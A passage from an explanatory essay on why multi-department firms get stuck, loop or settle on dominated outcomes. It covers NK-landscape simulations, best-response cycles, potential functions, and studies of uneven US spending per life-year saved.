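The centralized pattern is easy to search because most decisions become obvious once the core ones are settled. At K = 2, the three core decisions have eight possible settings, and each setting has only one best way to fill in the other nine decisions, so there can be at most eight peaks. In the dependent pattern, changing one of the nine independent decisions can move the total by at most 1/12 through its own contribution, but it also redraws the contributions of the three sensitive decisions, which can move the total by as much as 3/12. Those redraws are effectively random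 and often outweigh the improvement, so the searcher keeps running into small peaks. In a firm with no interactions, making one of the twelve decisions depend on all the others raises the average number of peaks from 1 to 58.

Real products may also have interaction patterns that create more local peaks than random patterns do. When Rivkin and Siggelkow used the interactions among thirteen elements of a car's brake system, they found 61.2 peaks on average, against 53.0 for a random pattern with slightly more interactions. The pattern from a Kodak cartridge project with fourteen tasks produced 57.6, against 53.3 for a random pattern. But only the interaction patterns came from the real projects, and the computer drew the contributions at random.

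Being stuck also depends on how far the searcher looks. A firm in Case 1 that considered changing two decisions at once would find 11 immediately. Rivkin and Siggelkow compared firms that consider one change at a time with firms that consider up to two, with no penalty for searching more widely. At K = 2, the wider search added 0.023 to final performance under the centralized pattern and 0.068 under the dependent one, on a scale where 1 is the best available total. In *When Does Design Thinking Work?*, the main landscape has four local optima for a team that varies one feature at a time and two for a team that varies two at a time. The paper's twenty NK landscapes, with fourteen features each, have between 1 and 185 local optima for a team that varies one feature at a time, with a median of 38.

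All these counts concern a single score, so they can only reveal cases where the system has missed something better. No one in the models has to consent, and a direct offer of the best joint policy would always succeed.

A consent rule could roughly triple the number of sticking points. Suppose two departments, A and B, each control six of twelve decisions at K = 11, where every change redraws all the contributions, and each vetoes any change that lowers its own score. A joint policy is then a sticking point for one-step changes if none of its twelve neighbours is better for both departments. If the policy and its neighbours are listed in order of A's score, highest first, a policy has no alternative on the list that is better for both departments if its B score is the highest so far. The chance of this is 1 for the first policy, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on down to 1/13.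 These chances add up to about 3.18. The original policy is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so its chance of being a sticking point is 3.18/13, or about 24%. That makes about 1,002 sticking points among the 4,096 joint policies, compared with 315 peaks of the total score.

Every peak of the total is also a sticking point under the vetoes, because a neighbour that was better for both departments would have a higher total. At the remaining 687 or so sticking points, some single change would raise the total, but one department vetoes it. So in this extreme case, about two-thirds of the firm's sticking points involve a refusal. The share would differ on smoother landscapes, and in a firm where departments judged changes partly by the total.

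### Changing who decides

If sticking points depend on who has to agree, reorganizing a firm should release it from some of them. Rivkin and Siggelkow tested this with three firms that each made eight fully interdependent decisions. One was integrated, one was decentralized, and the third was decentralized for 50 periods and integrated after that. The integrated firm did better than the decentralized one at first but fell behind in the long run, because it accepted only changes that raised the total and so stopped at the first peak it reached. The decentralized firm moved whenever either manager saw a gain for their own department, which carried it past poor peaks. The firm that switched structure did best, exploring widely while it was decentralized and then accepting only changes that raised the total.

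A period of decentralization doesn't help every firm. Without interactions among decisions, all three firms reached the same peak. If a firm started close to the best joint policy, integration from the outset worked better, because decentralization took the firm too far from it.

Rivkin and Siggelkow use this to reinterpret a well-known reversal at the broker Charles Schwab. In 1995 Schwab set up an independent online unit, e.schwab, with its own profits and losses. It charged a flat price per trade and offered limited service, while the traditional business charged on a sliding scale. Customers found the two sets of prices confusing, and in 1998 Schwab merged the units and gave all customers flat commissions and full service. Rivkin and Siggelkow suggest that the separate unit, which could be seen as a mistake Schwab had to undo, may have helped the company find a combination it would otherwise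 have missed.

The simulation of the integrated firm leaves out a third possibility. Someone at Schwab may have thought of combining flat commissions with full service before 1995, and managers who relied on the old commissions may have blocked it. In that case, creating a separate unit would have removed their veto. The reorganization would look the same whether Schwab had missed the combination or managers had blocked it. Telling which happened would take evidence of whether anyone proposed the combination earlier and what reply they got.

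A veto can also help a firm search if the person who holds it judges changes by the firm's total performance. Rivkin and Siggelkow simulated a problem that splits cleanly into two independent halves and gave each department a mixture of decisions from both. With a chief executive who could reject changes that hurt the firm, this firm outperformed one whose departments each handled a separate half. Because of the overlap, changes in one department kept moving the other off its sticking points. Without the chief executive, the overlapping structure performed worst of those they compared.

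### People searching rugged landscapes

Simulated managers follow whatever rule the modeller writes, so researchers have also given these search problems to people. Stephan Billinger, Nils Stieglitz and Terry Schumacher introduced the method in 2014 with *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, a laboratory experiment in which participants looked for good combinations on NK landscapes of varying complexity. Participants who had just found an improvement searched near it, and those who kept failing gradually tried more distant combinations. Complexity affected their behaviour only indirectly, by changing how often they succeeded. Compared with the simple climber in most simulations, people gave up on local improvements too early, so they were more likely to move away before reaching a peak and less likely to get stuck on one.

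Stefano Benincasa, Marco Faillo and Billinger used the same kind of task in a chapter of Benincasa's doctoral thesis at the University of Trento. Seventy-two students designed images for an imaginary space traveller by switching ten symbols on or off, which allowed 1,024 combinations. They learned what the traveller would pay for an image only after submitting it. Each student faced a smooth landscape with one peak and a rugged one with 32, and started from the worst image on each. Half the students had 10 attempts per landscape and half had 20. They could change as many symbols as they liked, and the screen showed all their earlier images and payments.

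On the smooth landscape, 56.9% of the students found the best image, but nobody did on the rugged one. That isn't surprising, because 20 attempts cover only about 2% of the possibilities. The students with 20 attempts still averaged 0.81 out of a possible 1 on the rugged landscape. When they tried something new there, they changed one symbol of their best image so far 53% of the time, two symbols 18% of the time and three or more 28% of the time. Changing two symbols at once can cross a gap like the one between 00 and 11 in Case 1, but a landscape with ten decisions has 45 possible pairs to try.

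The same students spent about a third of their attempts on the rugged landscape repeating the best image they had found. Not all of this was a failure to search. Repeating a good image earned a known payment, while trying another could earn less, and there were fewer chances to use any discovery as the attempts ran out. Even someone sure that better images exist can coherently stop looking for them. An observer needs to know what a stuck system would have given up by searching further before judging it a poor searcher.

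Billinger, Srikanth and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and exploitation in complex search tasks*, ran further experiments on how people make two separate decisions together, whether to stop searching and where to look next. Like the earlier studies, these concern individuals. A participant who works alone needs nobody's consent, so the experiments can show people missing a better combination but cannot show a group refusing one.

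To detect refusals, an experimenter could give two people the same task, with each controlling half the symbols and receiving a separate payment, and require both to approve every change. Once a pair stopped making changes, the experimenter would show them a distant combination and what each would earn from it. Other pairs would start at that distant combination and be offered the one where the first pairs had stopped. If most pairs in both conditions chose the combination with the higher total, the first pairs would have stopped because they had missed a better alternative. If pairs in both conditions kept the combination they already had, they would be behaving like the second firm in Case 1, provided that switching was free and they believed the figures.

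## When the system keeps changing: outdated information or a real cycle?

A firm that never settles leaves a much longer record of moves than a stuck one. It returns to joint policies it had dropped, and any ranking of policies an observer writes down will eventually conflict with one of its moves. The firm may have cyclic preferences, but the same pattern can arise when its departments act on outdated information about each other, or when it attends to one goal at a time. These causes need different remedies.

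### Case 2: two departments that collide

Suppose there is a job, such as answering customer complaints, that exactly one of two departments should do. Each department chooses 1 to do it or 0 to leave it, and both care only about the total:

| Joint policy | Total |
|---|---|
| 00 | 6 |
| 10 | 16 |
| 01 | 16 |
| 11 | 6 |

At 00, departments A and B each calculate that taking on the job would raise the total from 6 to 16. If both act at once, the firm moves to 11, where the total is still 6. Each department then calculates that dropping the job would raise the total to 16, so both drop it and the firm returns to 00. The firm will alternate between 00 and 11 forever, with each department expecting 16 every time and getting 6.

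If the departments take turns, A takes on the job and the total rises to 16. B sees that joining in would cut it to 6 and leaves things as they are. The firm would also reach 16 if each department tossed a coin to decide whether to act on an improvement. Each period would then have a 50% chance that exactly one department moves, so the firm would get there after two periods on average.

The alternation between 00 and 11 is therefore not evidence of inconsistent preferences. Neither department ever compared those two joint policies, which have the same total anyway. The departments' forecasts were wrong because each assumed that the other would not change its policy.

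Taking turns doesn't help if news travels slowly. Suppose A and B alternate, but each knows the other's choice only as it stood before the other's latest turn:

| Turn | Who moves | What the mover thinks the other has chosen | What the mover chooses | Joint policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
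| 5 | A | 1 | 0 | 00 | 6 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 0 | 00 | 6 |

Turn 7 repeats turn 1. The firm reaches 16 twice in every six turns and leaves it both times, because the next department to move is acting on outdated information. With current information, B would have stayed at 0 on turn 2 and the firm would have stopped there.

### Collisions in engineering projects

Large engineering projects run into this problem because many teams work on connected parts at the same time. Mihm, Loch and Huchzermeier (2003), in *Problem-Solving Oscillations in Complex Engineering Projects*, built a mathematical model of a project in which each component has its own local decisions. Even components with simple performance functions produced a rugged landscape once they depended on each other. Under some conditions the design kept oscillating, and under others it drifted towards a poor solution. The paper derives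 several remedies, including dividing the product into parts that affect each other less, communicating decisions immediately, and exchanging preliminary information. The last two work by changing what each designer knows.

A constructed example shows why the size of a project can matter even when everybody shares one objective. Each of n engineers sets the power draw of one component, and x is how far that draw is above the plan. The total for the project is

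V = −½(x₁² + … + x_n²) − 0.2 × (the sum of x_i × x_j over all pairs of engineers)

This landscape has a single peak, where every component is exactly on plan. An engineer who treats the other settings as fixed does best by going 0.2 units below plan for each unit that the others, added together, are above it. Say every component starts 10 units above plan and all the engineers revise at once:

| Engineers | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
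|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | −6 | 3.6 | −2.2 |
| 6 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| 8 | 10 | −14 | 19.6 | −27.4 |

A project with four engineers settles down, one with six swings back and forth forever, and one with eight gets worse every round. If the engineers instead revised one at a time, each seeing the latest settings, every revision would raise V, and a project of any size would approach the plan.

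Delays of this kind occur in real projects. *Information hiding in product development* (Yassine, Joglekar and colleagues, 2003) studies "design churn", in which the number of open problems rises and falls as a project goes on. A product development manager at a carmaker said of it, "We just churn and chase our tails". In the paper's model, local teams report continually to a team that integrates the whole system, but that team releases its feedback only at intervals, so the local teams work from old information in between.

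A simplified example with made-up numbers shows the effect. A local team has 100 open problems and solves half of them every week. Each problem open in a given week also creates, on average, 0.2 integration problems, which the system team collects and hands to the local team every fourth week. The local team's count goes 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and then jumps to 43.75, because 37.5 new problems arrive together. It then falls again until week 8, when it jumps to about 19, so the project churns but still finishes. Yassine and colleagues found churn both in projects that converge and in projects that don't, so an observer can't tell from a few reversals whether a project will settle. They deliberately left out other sources of churn, such as customers who change their requirements and tests that measure performance badly.

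*A Complex Systems Perspective on Concurrent Engineering* (Braha, Klein and colleagues, 2003), the introduction to a journal issue on such projects, describes Boeing's redesign of the 767-F aircraft. Engineers had to rework roughly 25–30% of design decisions, and changes and rework consumed about half of the labour budget. Some conflicts went unnoticed for days or months, and some kinds of change needed as many as 15 rounds before the design was consistent. The late detection suggests that teams were working from outdated information, but we can't tell from these figures whether they also wanted different things. The rounds did eventually end, so this was a slow search rather than an endless cycle.

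Schlick and Demissie (2011), in *Project Dynamics and Emergent Complexity*, use "design churn" and "problem-solving oscillations" for the same pattern. They argue that people's unpredictable errors add to it, and that a project stuck in it must ultimately be abandoned to break the cycle.

### Case 3: two departments that want different things

Now give the departments separate scores:

| Joint policy | A's score | B's score | Total |
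|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 01 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 11 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

A does well when the two choices match, and B does well when they differ. Styling and manufacturing might be in this position if one wants each model to share its parts with the last and the other wants it to look new. With departmental rewards, the firm goes round the table:

- From 00, B switches to 1 and raises its score from 1 to 7. A's falls from 9 to 1.
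- From 01, A switches to 1 and raises its score from 1 to 9. B's falls from 7 to 1.
- From 11, B switches back to 0 and again gains 6.
- From 10, A switches back to 0 and again gains 8, and the firm is at 00.

Changing the timing makes no difference in Case 3, because at each joint policy only one department wants to move. The departments aren't misinformed either, since each mover gets exactly the gain it expected and keeps it until the other department responds. An observer who has the departments' forecasts can therefore tell Case 3 from Case 2, where the forecasts are wrong every time. The joint policies alone may not be enough, because someone who looked at Case 3 after every second move would record 00, 11, 00, 11, as in Case 2.

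If the moves are treated as the firm's own choices, the firm has a true preference cycle: it prefers 01 to 00, 11 to 01, 10 to 11, and 00 to 10. Yet each department ranks the four joint policies consistently and always follows its ranking. Majority votes in a committee can cycle in the same way even when every member's preferences are consistent.

Both departments could also do better than the loop, where A averages 5 and B averages 4 over a full round. If scores could be transferred like money, A could pay B 3.5 every turn to leave the firm at 00, which would give A 5.5 and B 4.5. They would need a way to enforce the deal, because B could take the payment and switch anyway.

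With a common objective, the loop disappears as long as the departments take turns. At 00 and 11 the total is 10 and any single change lowers it to 8, so the firm stays. From 01 or 10, one move raises the total to 10 and the firm stops. If both departments moved at once from 01, each expecting to raise the total to 10, the firm would land on configuration 10, where the total is 8, and then jump back to 01.

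### Why some systems cannot loop

In 1996 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley worked out when loops like the one in Case 3 are possible. They considered systems with finitely many joint policies, where one part moves at a time, knows the current joint policy, and makes only improving moves. Loops are impossible exactly when the system has a potential function, a single score over joint policies that rises with every improving move by any part.

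A potential function rules out loops. Every move raises the function's value, so the system can never return to a joint policy it has left, and since there are finitely many joint policies, it must eventually stop. In Case 3, a potential function would have to rise at every step from 00 to 01 to 11 to 10 and back to 00. It would then be higher at 00 than at 00, which is impossible.

The converse takes a small construction. If no loop exists, give each joint policy a score equal to the number of joint policies from which improving moves can reach it, counting itself. An improving move from d to e then always raises the score, because every joint policy that can reach d can also reach e, and e counts itself as well. Case 1 with separate scores and no vetoes is an example. The improving moves there are 01 to 11, 11 to 10, 10 to 00 and 01 to 00, which gives these scores:

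| Joint policy | Joint policies that can reach it | Potential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 01 | 1 | 6 |
| 11 | 01, 11 | 2 | 18 |
| 10 | 01, 11, 10 | 3 | 8 |
| 00 | all four | 4 | 12 |

The potential rises with every move even though the firm's total drops from 18 to 8 along the way. So the absence of loops doesn't mean the departments are raising it.

When the parts do share a common objective, that objective is itself a potential function, because a move counts as improving only if it raises the total. With departmental rewards, a loop needs influence in both directions. If neither department affects the other, a move that raises A's score leaves B's unchanged, so the sum of the two rises and serves as the potential function. If B's choices affect A but A's don't affect B, B improves until no move raises its score, and then A does the same.

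Most NK models have plenty of it. Suppose a firm has eight decisions, four in each department, and K = 7, so changing any decision redraws all the contributions. If we vary one of A's decisions and one of B's and hold the other six fixed, we get a square of four joint policies like the one in Case 3. For each of B's two options, A is equally likely to prefer either of its own, and the same holds for B. Of the 16 equally likely combinations of preferences, two are loops, one in each direction, so the chance of a loop is 1/8.

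The firm has 4 × 4 × 64 = 1,024 such squares, and on average 128 of them are loops. Any one pair of decisions has 64 separate squares, and the chance that none of them is a loop is (7/8)^64, or about 1 in 5,000, so a potential function almost never exists in this setting. But a firm that enters a loop may still leave it, because either manager may find a better change that leads out of the square.

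Managers would still loop often even if they could compare every setting of their own decisions at once, instead of one change at a time. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) studies this situation as a game with random payoffs, in which two players take turns choosing the best response to each other. It gives formulas for how often such games have loops and how often they have stable points, where neither player wants to change. For two departments with four yes/no decisions each, and so 16 settings each, the formulas give an average of one stable point and about 0.85 loops when payoffs are independent, which corresponds to departmental rewards at K = 7. With a common payoff, there are no loops and an average of about 8.3 stable points.

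Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, calculated the chance that two players with independent payoffs end up at a stable point. If each player has m options, the chance is about √(π/m) when m is large. For two departments, that is about two in five with 16 options each and one in five with 64. Otherwise they loop. A common objective removes the loops, but it also gives the firm more stable points where it can get stuck, and only one of them is the best.

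### One goal at a time

A firm may also keep changing even when its departments agree and its information is up to date. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), the management theorists Richard Cyert and James March described sequential attention to goals. A firm under pressure both to smooth production and to satisfy customers may do first one and then the other. Handling the goals at different times lets it avoid weighing one against the other.

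Suppose a factory can schedule long production runs, which are cheap, or short ones, which get orders out faster:

| Plan | Cost score | Delivery score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long runs | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Short runs | 4 | 9 | 13 |

The managers look at costs one quarter and choose long runs, then look at delivery the next and choose short runs, and they keep alternating. If they added the two scores, they would choose short runs and keep them. Albert and Csaszar's Alternate rule is similar, and changing goals can help a firm that uses it move off a local optimum. But these managers have only two plans, so they have nothing left to discover after the first year.

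Before calling the factory inconsistent, an observer should check whether anything carries over from one quarter to the next. Long runs may build up a backlog of late orders that short runs then clear. Choosing long runs when there is no backlog and short runs when there is a large one is consistent, just as it is consistent to turn the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm. The case for inconsistency is much stronger if the factory switches by the calendar, regardless of the backlog.

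Case 3 and the factory both involve two conflicting scores. In Case 3, each department always uses its own score. If A alone made both decisions, the firm would stay at 00, even though A ignores B's score. At the factory, one group of managers already makes every decision, but the score they use changes.

### Finding the change that ends the loop

These causes suggest a test for a system that an experimenter can run again, such as a simulation or a team of AI agents. Let the parts take turns, and see whether the loop ends. If it doesn't, keep the turns and also give every part up-to-date information about the others. If the loop still continues, keep both changes and have every part judge its moves by the total:

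| Change | Case 2 | Case 2 with late news | Case 3 | One goal at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | loop ends | loop continues | loop continues | loop continues |
| Turns and current information | – | loop ends | loop continues | loop continues |
| Turns, current information and a common objective | – | – | loop ends | loop ends |

The changes have to be made in this order, each added to the ones before it. An experimenter who started with the common objective in Case 3 and let both departments keep moving at the same time could see the firm jump between 01 and 10, and might conclude that the departments' aims had nothing to do with the problem.

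Even if taking turns ends the loop, the parts may still have different preferences. For example, two departments may prefer different arrangements, both workable, and keep missing both because they change at the same time. Taking turns would let them settle on one, though they would still disagree about which is better. The turn test can show that timing caused the loop, but to find out whether the parts agree, the experimenter has to compare how each part ranks the joint policies.

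With three or more parts, the order in which they move also matters. In an example from Heinrich and colleagues, three players each have two options. If the players move in the fixed order 1, 2, 3, they cycle through four joint policies forever. If the next player to move is chosen at random, they eventually reach the game's one stable point.

In large games with independent payoffs, players who move in a fixed order almost never settle, while players who move in a random order almost always do if a stable point exists. With only two players, the chance of settling is the same for both orders. Where there is a potential function, either order leads to a stable point. So if the parts of a system have current information and loop in a fixed order but settle in a random one, their aims conflict, even though changing the order ended the loop.

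Some remedies stop a loop without revealing its cause. In the issue that Braha and colleagues introduce, Loch, Mihm and Huchzermeier report that designers who give up the last few percent of performance on their own components may shorten a project disproportionately. In Case 3, if both departments ignored any gain below 7, B would never move and the firm would stay at 00. The conflict would remain, and B would lose by it.

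Noise can also make the test unreliable. If each trial of a policy gives a different score, two departments with a common objective, current information and strict turns may still reverse each other, because whichever policy had the luckier trial looks better. The experimenter should average several trials of the policies in the loop before attributing the reversals to the departments' aims. In a system without noise or chance, one repetition is enough, because if the joint policy, the information each part holds and the next part to move are all the same as at some earlier time, the system must repeat everything that followed.

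Nobody can rerun a real firm, but managers sometimes make one of these changes for their own reasons. Microsoft's daily builds, which Yassine and colleagues mention as an example of nearly instant feedback, are close to the second change. If a software team stopped reversing itself after adopting daily builds, that would be some evidence that outdated information had caused the reversals, though teams that change their process usually change other things too.

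### Whether undoing each other's work is irrational

In Rivkin and Siggelkow's 2006 comparison, the firm whose departments undid each other's work outperformed the firm that never accepted a change for the worse. The reversals moved the first firm past poor local optima. The firm that integrated after a decentralized period did better still, and the exact length of that period made little difference.

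A permanently decentralized firm may keep changing indefinitely, but Rivkin and Siggelkow point out that it may also stop at a sticking point, where some change would help the firm but not the department that would have to make it. In earlier simulations, reported in *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003) also found that temporary decentralization helped when interactions were pervasive, though it lowered performance in the short run. The best decentralized period tended to be longer when there were more interactions.

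The decentralized firm in these simulations has two of the causes of endless change. Its departments move in the same period, as in Case 2, and each cares only about its own score, as in Case 3. The comparison can't measure how much each cause contributes, but only departmental rewards can move a firm off a peak in the total score. If both managers judged single changes by the total, neither would see an improvement at a peak, so the firm would stay there whether or not they moved at the same time. Collisions could at most affect which peak it reached.

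Reorganizing can help even though the integrated structure does worse when a firm has it from the start. Rivkin and Siggelkow explain that each structure has its own sticking points, and some joint policies are sticking points for both. These shared ones tend to have high totals, since search under either structure finds no improvement on them. A firm that changes its structure moves away from a sticking point that belongs only to the old structure, which tends to be worse, but stays at a shared one.

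They compare the gradual move from searching to settling with simulated annealing, a technique for solving hard optimization problems. In its standard form, the program accepts any improvement, and accepts a change that lowers the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). T falls as the search goes on. At T = 0.1, the program accepts a loss of 0.05 about 61% of the time, and at T = 0.01 less than 1% of the time. Early in the run it often reverses its own changes, but nobody calls it incoherent for that, because its designer chose the rule to get a good final result.

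A chief executive who decentralizes a firm for a while to explore can be defended in the same way. The executive can rank organizational structures by their expected long-run total, choose the best one, and accept that some of the resulting moves will lower the total. This choice is coherent as long as the executive includes those losses in the ranking. A firm that needs good results soon, or that already has nearly the right policy, may do better to integrate at once. Rivkin and Siggelkow suggest that the fund manager Vanguard could add internet services without a separate unit because its policy was already close to the right one, since it dealt with its customers directly and by mail, while Schwab had to change much more.

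The department managers in the simulation have no such plan. Each tries to raise their own department's score, and the wide search is an unintended by-product. If nobody ends the decentralized period, the firm also keeps abandoning good policies as readily as bad ones. Someone could reduce that waste by recording the best joint policy so far and returning to it when the search ends. The reintegrated firm in the simulation doesn't do this, and climbs from whatever policy it has in period 50.

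## When the parts settle on choices that do not fit: consistent pursuit of an aim nobody holds

A firm can also settle on a joint policy that every department likes less than the one the firm started with, even when the departments overlook nothing and forecast correctly.

### Case 4: every move helps the department that makes it

Suppose two departments keep customer records in a shared format. Either can switch to a format of its own, which saves it 2 points' worth of work but costs the other department 5, because the other then has to convert records by hand. If 0 stands for the shared format and 1 for a private one, the scores are:

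| Joint policy | A's score | B's score | Total | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 01 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| 11 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

From 00, A gains 2 by switching, which lowers B's score to 1. B can then raise its score to 3 by switching too. At 11, neither department wants to switch back alone, because that would cut its score from 3 to 1. The firm stops there with half its original total. Game theorists call this pattern the Prisoner's Dilemma.

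The remedies for Case 2 don't help here. Each department does better with 1 whatever the other chooses, so taking turns or having more recent information wouldn't change its choice. Poor search isn't the cause either, since the firm started at the best joint policy and left it. The total has a single peak, at 00, and a firm that judged each single change by its effect on the total would return there from 11 in two steps, raising the total from 6 to 9 to 12.

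There is no cycle, because the last column of the table is a potential function, which rises by exactly what the mover gains. The firm's moves consistently raise this score, but every 2 points gained lower the total by 3. The potential is highest at 11 and lowest at 00, whereas A likes 10 best, B likes 01 best, and both prefer 00 to 11. Anyone who inferred the firm's aim from its moves would conclude that it wants as many private formats as possible, which nobody in the firm wants.

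Yildiz's (2024) lecture slides, *Potential Games*, list the Prisoner's Dilemma among the games whose players respond as though they had a common payoff function, despite considerable conflict between them. This similarity holds only for changes that one player makes alone, and it doesn't show what the players would pick if they could choose together.

### Whether a dominated outcome is incoherent

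If coherence means that one utility function fits a firm's choices, the firm in Case 4 is coherent, because the potential function fits both of its moves, from 00 to 10 and from 10 to 11. It still seems odd to call a firm coherent when it has gone from 12 to 6 and both its departments regret it.

Choices that do not fit together would fail a standard used by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he calls a strategy dominated if another does strictly better, and argues that anyone who avoids dominated strategies must behave as though they had consistent utilities. His main example comes from a psychology experiment about Robert, a hospital administrator who can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other things the hospital needs. Most participants were angry with Robert for even considering the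 question.

Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million. A $100,000 dialysis machine would save 3 lives, the $1 million transplant would save 1, and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses would save an expected 100. Robert cares only about how many lives he saves, and values money only for the lives it can save. If he pays for the transplant but refuses dialysis at $33,000 per life, he could save more people by moving money from the transplant to dialysis. Once no such move is left, his choices must fit a single price per life. He has taken the options that cost less than that price and refused those that cost more.

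Robert needn't have a price in mind. If he accepts everything up to $500,000 per life and refuses everything above $600,000, any price in between describes his choices equally well. The argument also doesn't apply to options too large for the budget, such as a $200 million programme that would save 100,000 lives. *Horseshoe theory meets cost benefit analysis horseshoe wins* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, similarly treats dollars per life as a useful baseline for allocating resources, not as a description of how people decide.

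Robert controls the whole budget. Now suppose that a hospital splits $2 million equally between two departments, and that every option costs $500,000:

| Option | Lives saved in department A | Lives saved in department B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 3 |
| Second | 6 | 1 |
| Third | 4 | 0 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 |

Each department buys its two best options, and the hospital saves 16 + 4 = 20 lives. If it moved $500,000 from B to A, it would save 1 fewer life in B and 4 more in A, for a total of 23. Moving another $500,000 would lose 3 lives and gain 2, so 23 is the most it can save. After the first transfer, all of the hospital's spending would be consistent with a single price per life. At $200,000, for instance, it would buy every option that costs less than that per life and no others. No single price is consistent with the equal split, because the hospital pays $500,000 to save a life in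 B but won't pay $125,000 to save one in A.

Each department spends its own money consistently, so the choices are inconsistent only when we treat the hospital as one chooser. Whether the equal split is dominated depends on what the departments care about. If both want the hospital to save as many people as possible, both prefer 23 lives to 20. But if each counts only its own patients, B would refuse the transfer, as it refused 11 in Case 1 with vetoes, because the number of lives B saves would fall from 4 to 3. In Case 4 both departments do worse by their own scores, so the outcome is dominated even though neither cares about the total.

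### What American programmes pay for a year of life

Researchers have looked for this kind of unevenness in real spending. Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, compared 57 American life-saving programmes and found that the cost of each life saved varied widely between agencies. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published estimates for 587 measures, from vaccinations to asbestos bans. The median cost of saving a year of life was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

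These figures show how much prices vary but not how many people die because of it. Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that number in 1996, and Tengs described the method in a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank. They took the 185 measures that had national figures for costs and effects, and asked experts what share of the people who could benefit from each measure received it. They then multiplied that share by the cost of reaching everyone to get current spending. For example, screening all black newborns for sickle cell disease would cost $226,876 a year, and about 80% were screened, so they put current spending at $181,501.

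Added up this way, the 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Tengs and Graham then calculated that the same money would have saved 1,230,000 years of life if it had gone first to the measures that saved a year of life most cheaply, until it ran out. By their estimate, reallocating the money could save 60,200 more lives a year, or as many lives as now for $31.1 billion less. The saving can exceed the budget because some measures, such as advising pregnant women to stop smoking, save more money than they cost.

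The reallocated budget would have paid for all measures that cost less than about $600,000 per year of life saved, and only those. Actual spending had no such cutoff. Screening newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved but missed a fifth of them, while radiation controls at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved and were fully in force. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to the screening would have gained 192 years of life at a loss of about three days.

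Tengs also shows that following a consistent spending rule isn't enough to save the most years of life. In an example with ten programmes and $210 million, current spending saves 7,645 years of life. Funding the cheapest programmes first would save 8,367, funding those that reach the most people first would save 8,999, and funding those with the lowest cost per year of life first would save 9,325. All three rules are consistent, but only the last takes into account the years of life each programme saves, which is the total Tengs wants to increase.

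Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, objects that the 1996 study counted some spending that never happened. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 of the study's 90 environmental measures into effect. Tengs said that the study assumed zero implementation for just 20 of its 185 measures, so it must have counted spending on at least 59 rules that were never in force. Tengs replied that, according to the experts, some companies might have adopted such measures anyway. Heinzerling finds it implausible that companies would voluntarily adopt controls this expensive.

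The objection is serious, but it can remove only part of the result. Tengs reports that the government regulations in the study cost $4.11 billion, about a fifth of the total. Even if all of that spending was imaginary, a budget one-fifth smaller would still save at least four-fifths as many years of life, or roughly 990,000, because the reallocation buys the best measures first. That is about 400,000 more than the study's estimate for current spending, compared with the original estimated gain of 638,000.

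Heinzerling's second objection is harder to quantify. The list includes some measures several times because different analysts estimated their costs very differently. The 1995 study lists arsenic controls at glass plants at both $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved. The phosphorus plants, which Tengs uses to illustrate waste, appear five times in the 1996 list. If the calculation moved money from an expensive estimate to a cheap estimate of the same rule, it counted a gain that nobody could obtain.

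### Aims other than saving lives

Uneven prices are wasteful only if the spending is wholly or mainly meant to save lives. Tengs accepts that environmental rules also protect ecosystems and that seat belts also prevent nonfatal injuries, and the study counts neither benefit. Heinzerling adds that the study's method involves moral choices. Counting years of life instead of lives favours the young. The study also discounts future years by 5% a year, so the last of 42 years gained counts as about an eighth of a year. Both choices make toxin controls look worse, because the benefit that analysts can most easily measure is preventing cancer, which tends to strike late in life and long after exposure.

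So a government might be entirely consistent in paying unequal amounts per year of life, because it cares about other things as well. But anyone who defends the spending this way has to name the other aims so that an observer can check them. Each year the phosphorus controls cost $2.8 million and save about half a year of life. At $600,000 per year of life, that saving is worth roughly $300,000, so the other benefits, perhaps illnesses avoided, would have to be worth about $2.5 million a year. The observer can then check whether the government pays similar amounts for the same benefits elsewhere. If it pays for them only at phosphorus plants, the explanation is no better than a reason the carmaker might invent after switching its front panels.

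The check requires the government to give its aims some weight. In The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*, the law professor Caroline Cecot criticizes the EPA under President Trump for no longer putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency says it still considers those benefits. Cecot replies that without those dollar values, nobody can meaningfully compare rules that differ in strictness and cost. She accepts that a president may choose a policy that worsens health, but wants the president to support it with sound analysis or openly choose it for other reasons.

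Some unevenness is wasteful whatever the aims are. Yudkowsky considers a Robert who values a 10-year-old's life above a 70-year-old's, and who might consistently give up 8 old people to save 2 children. Elsewhere, though, the same Robert gives up 1 child to save 2 old people. Suppose that two departments make these trades, the second one twice. Department A counts a child as worth five old people and department B counts everybody equally, and both care about all the hospital's patients:

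| Who trades | Children saved | Old people saved | Change by A's count | Change by B's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
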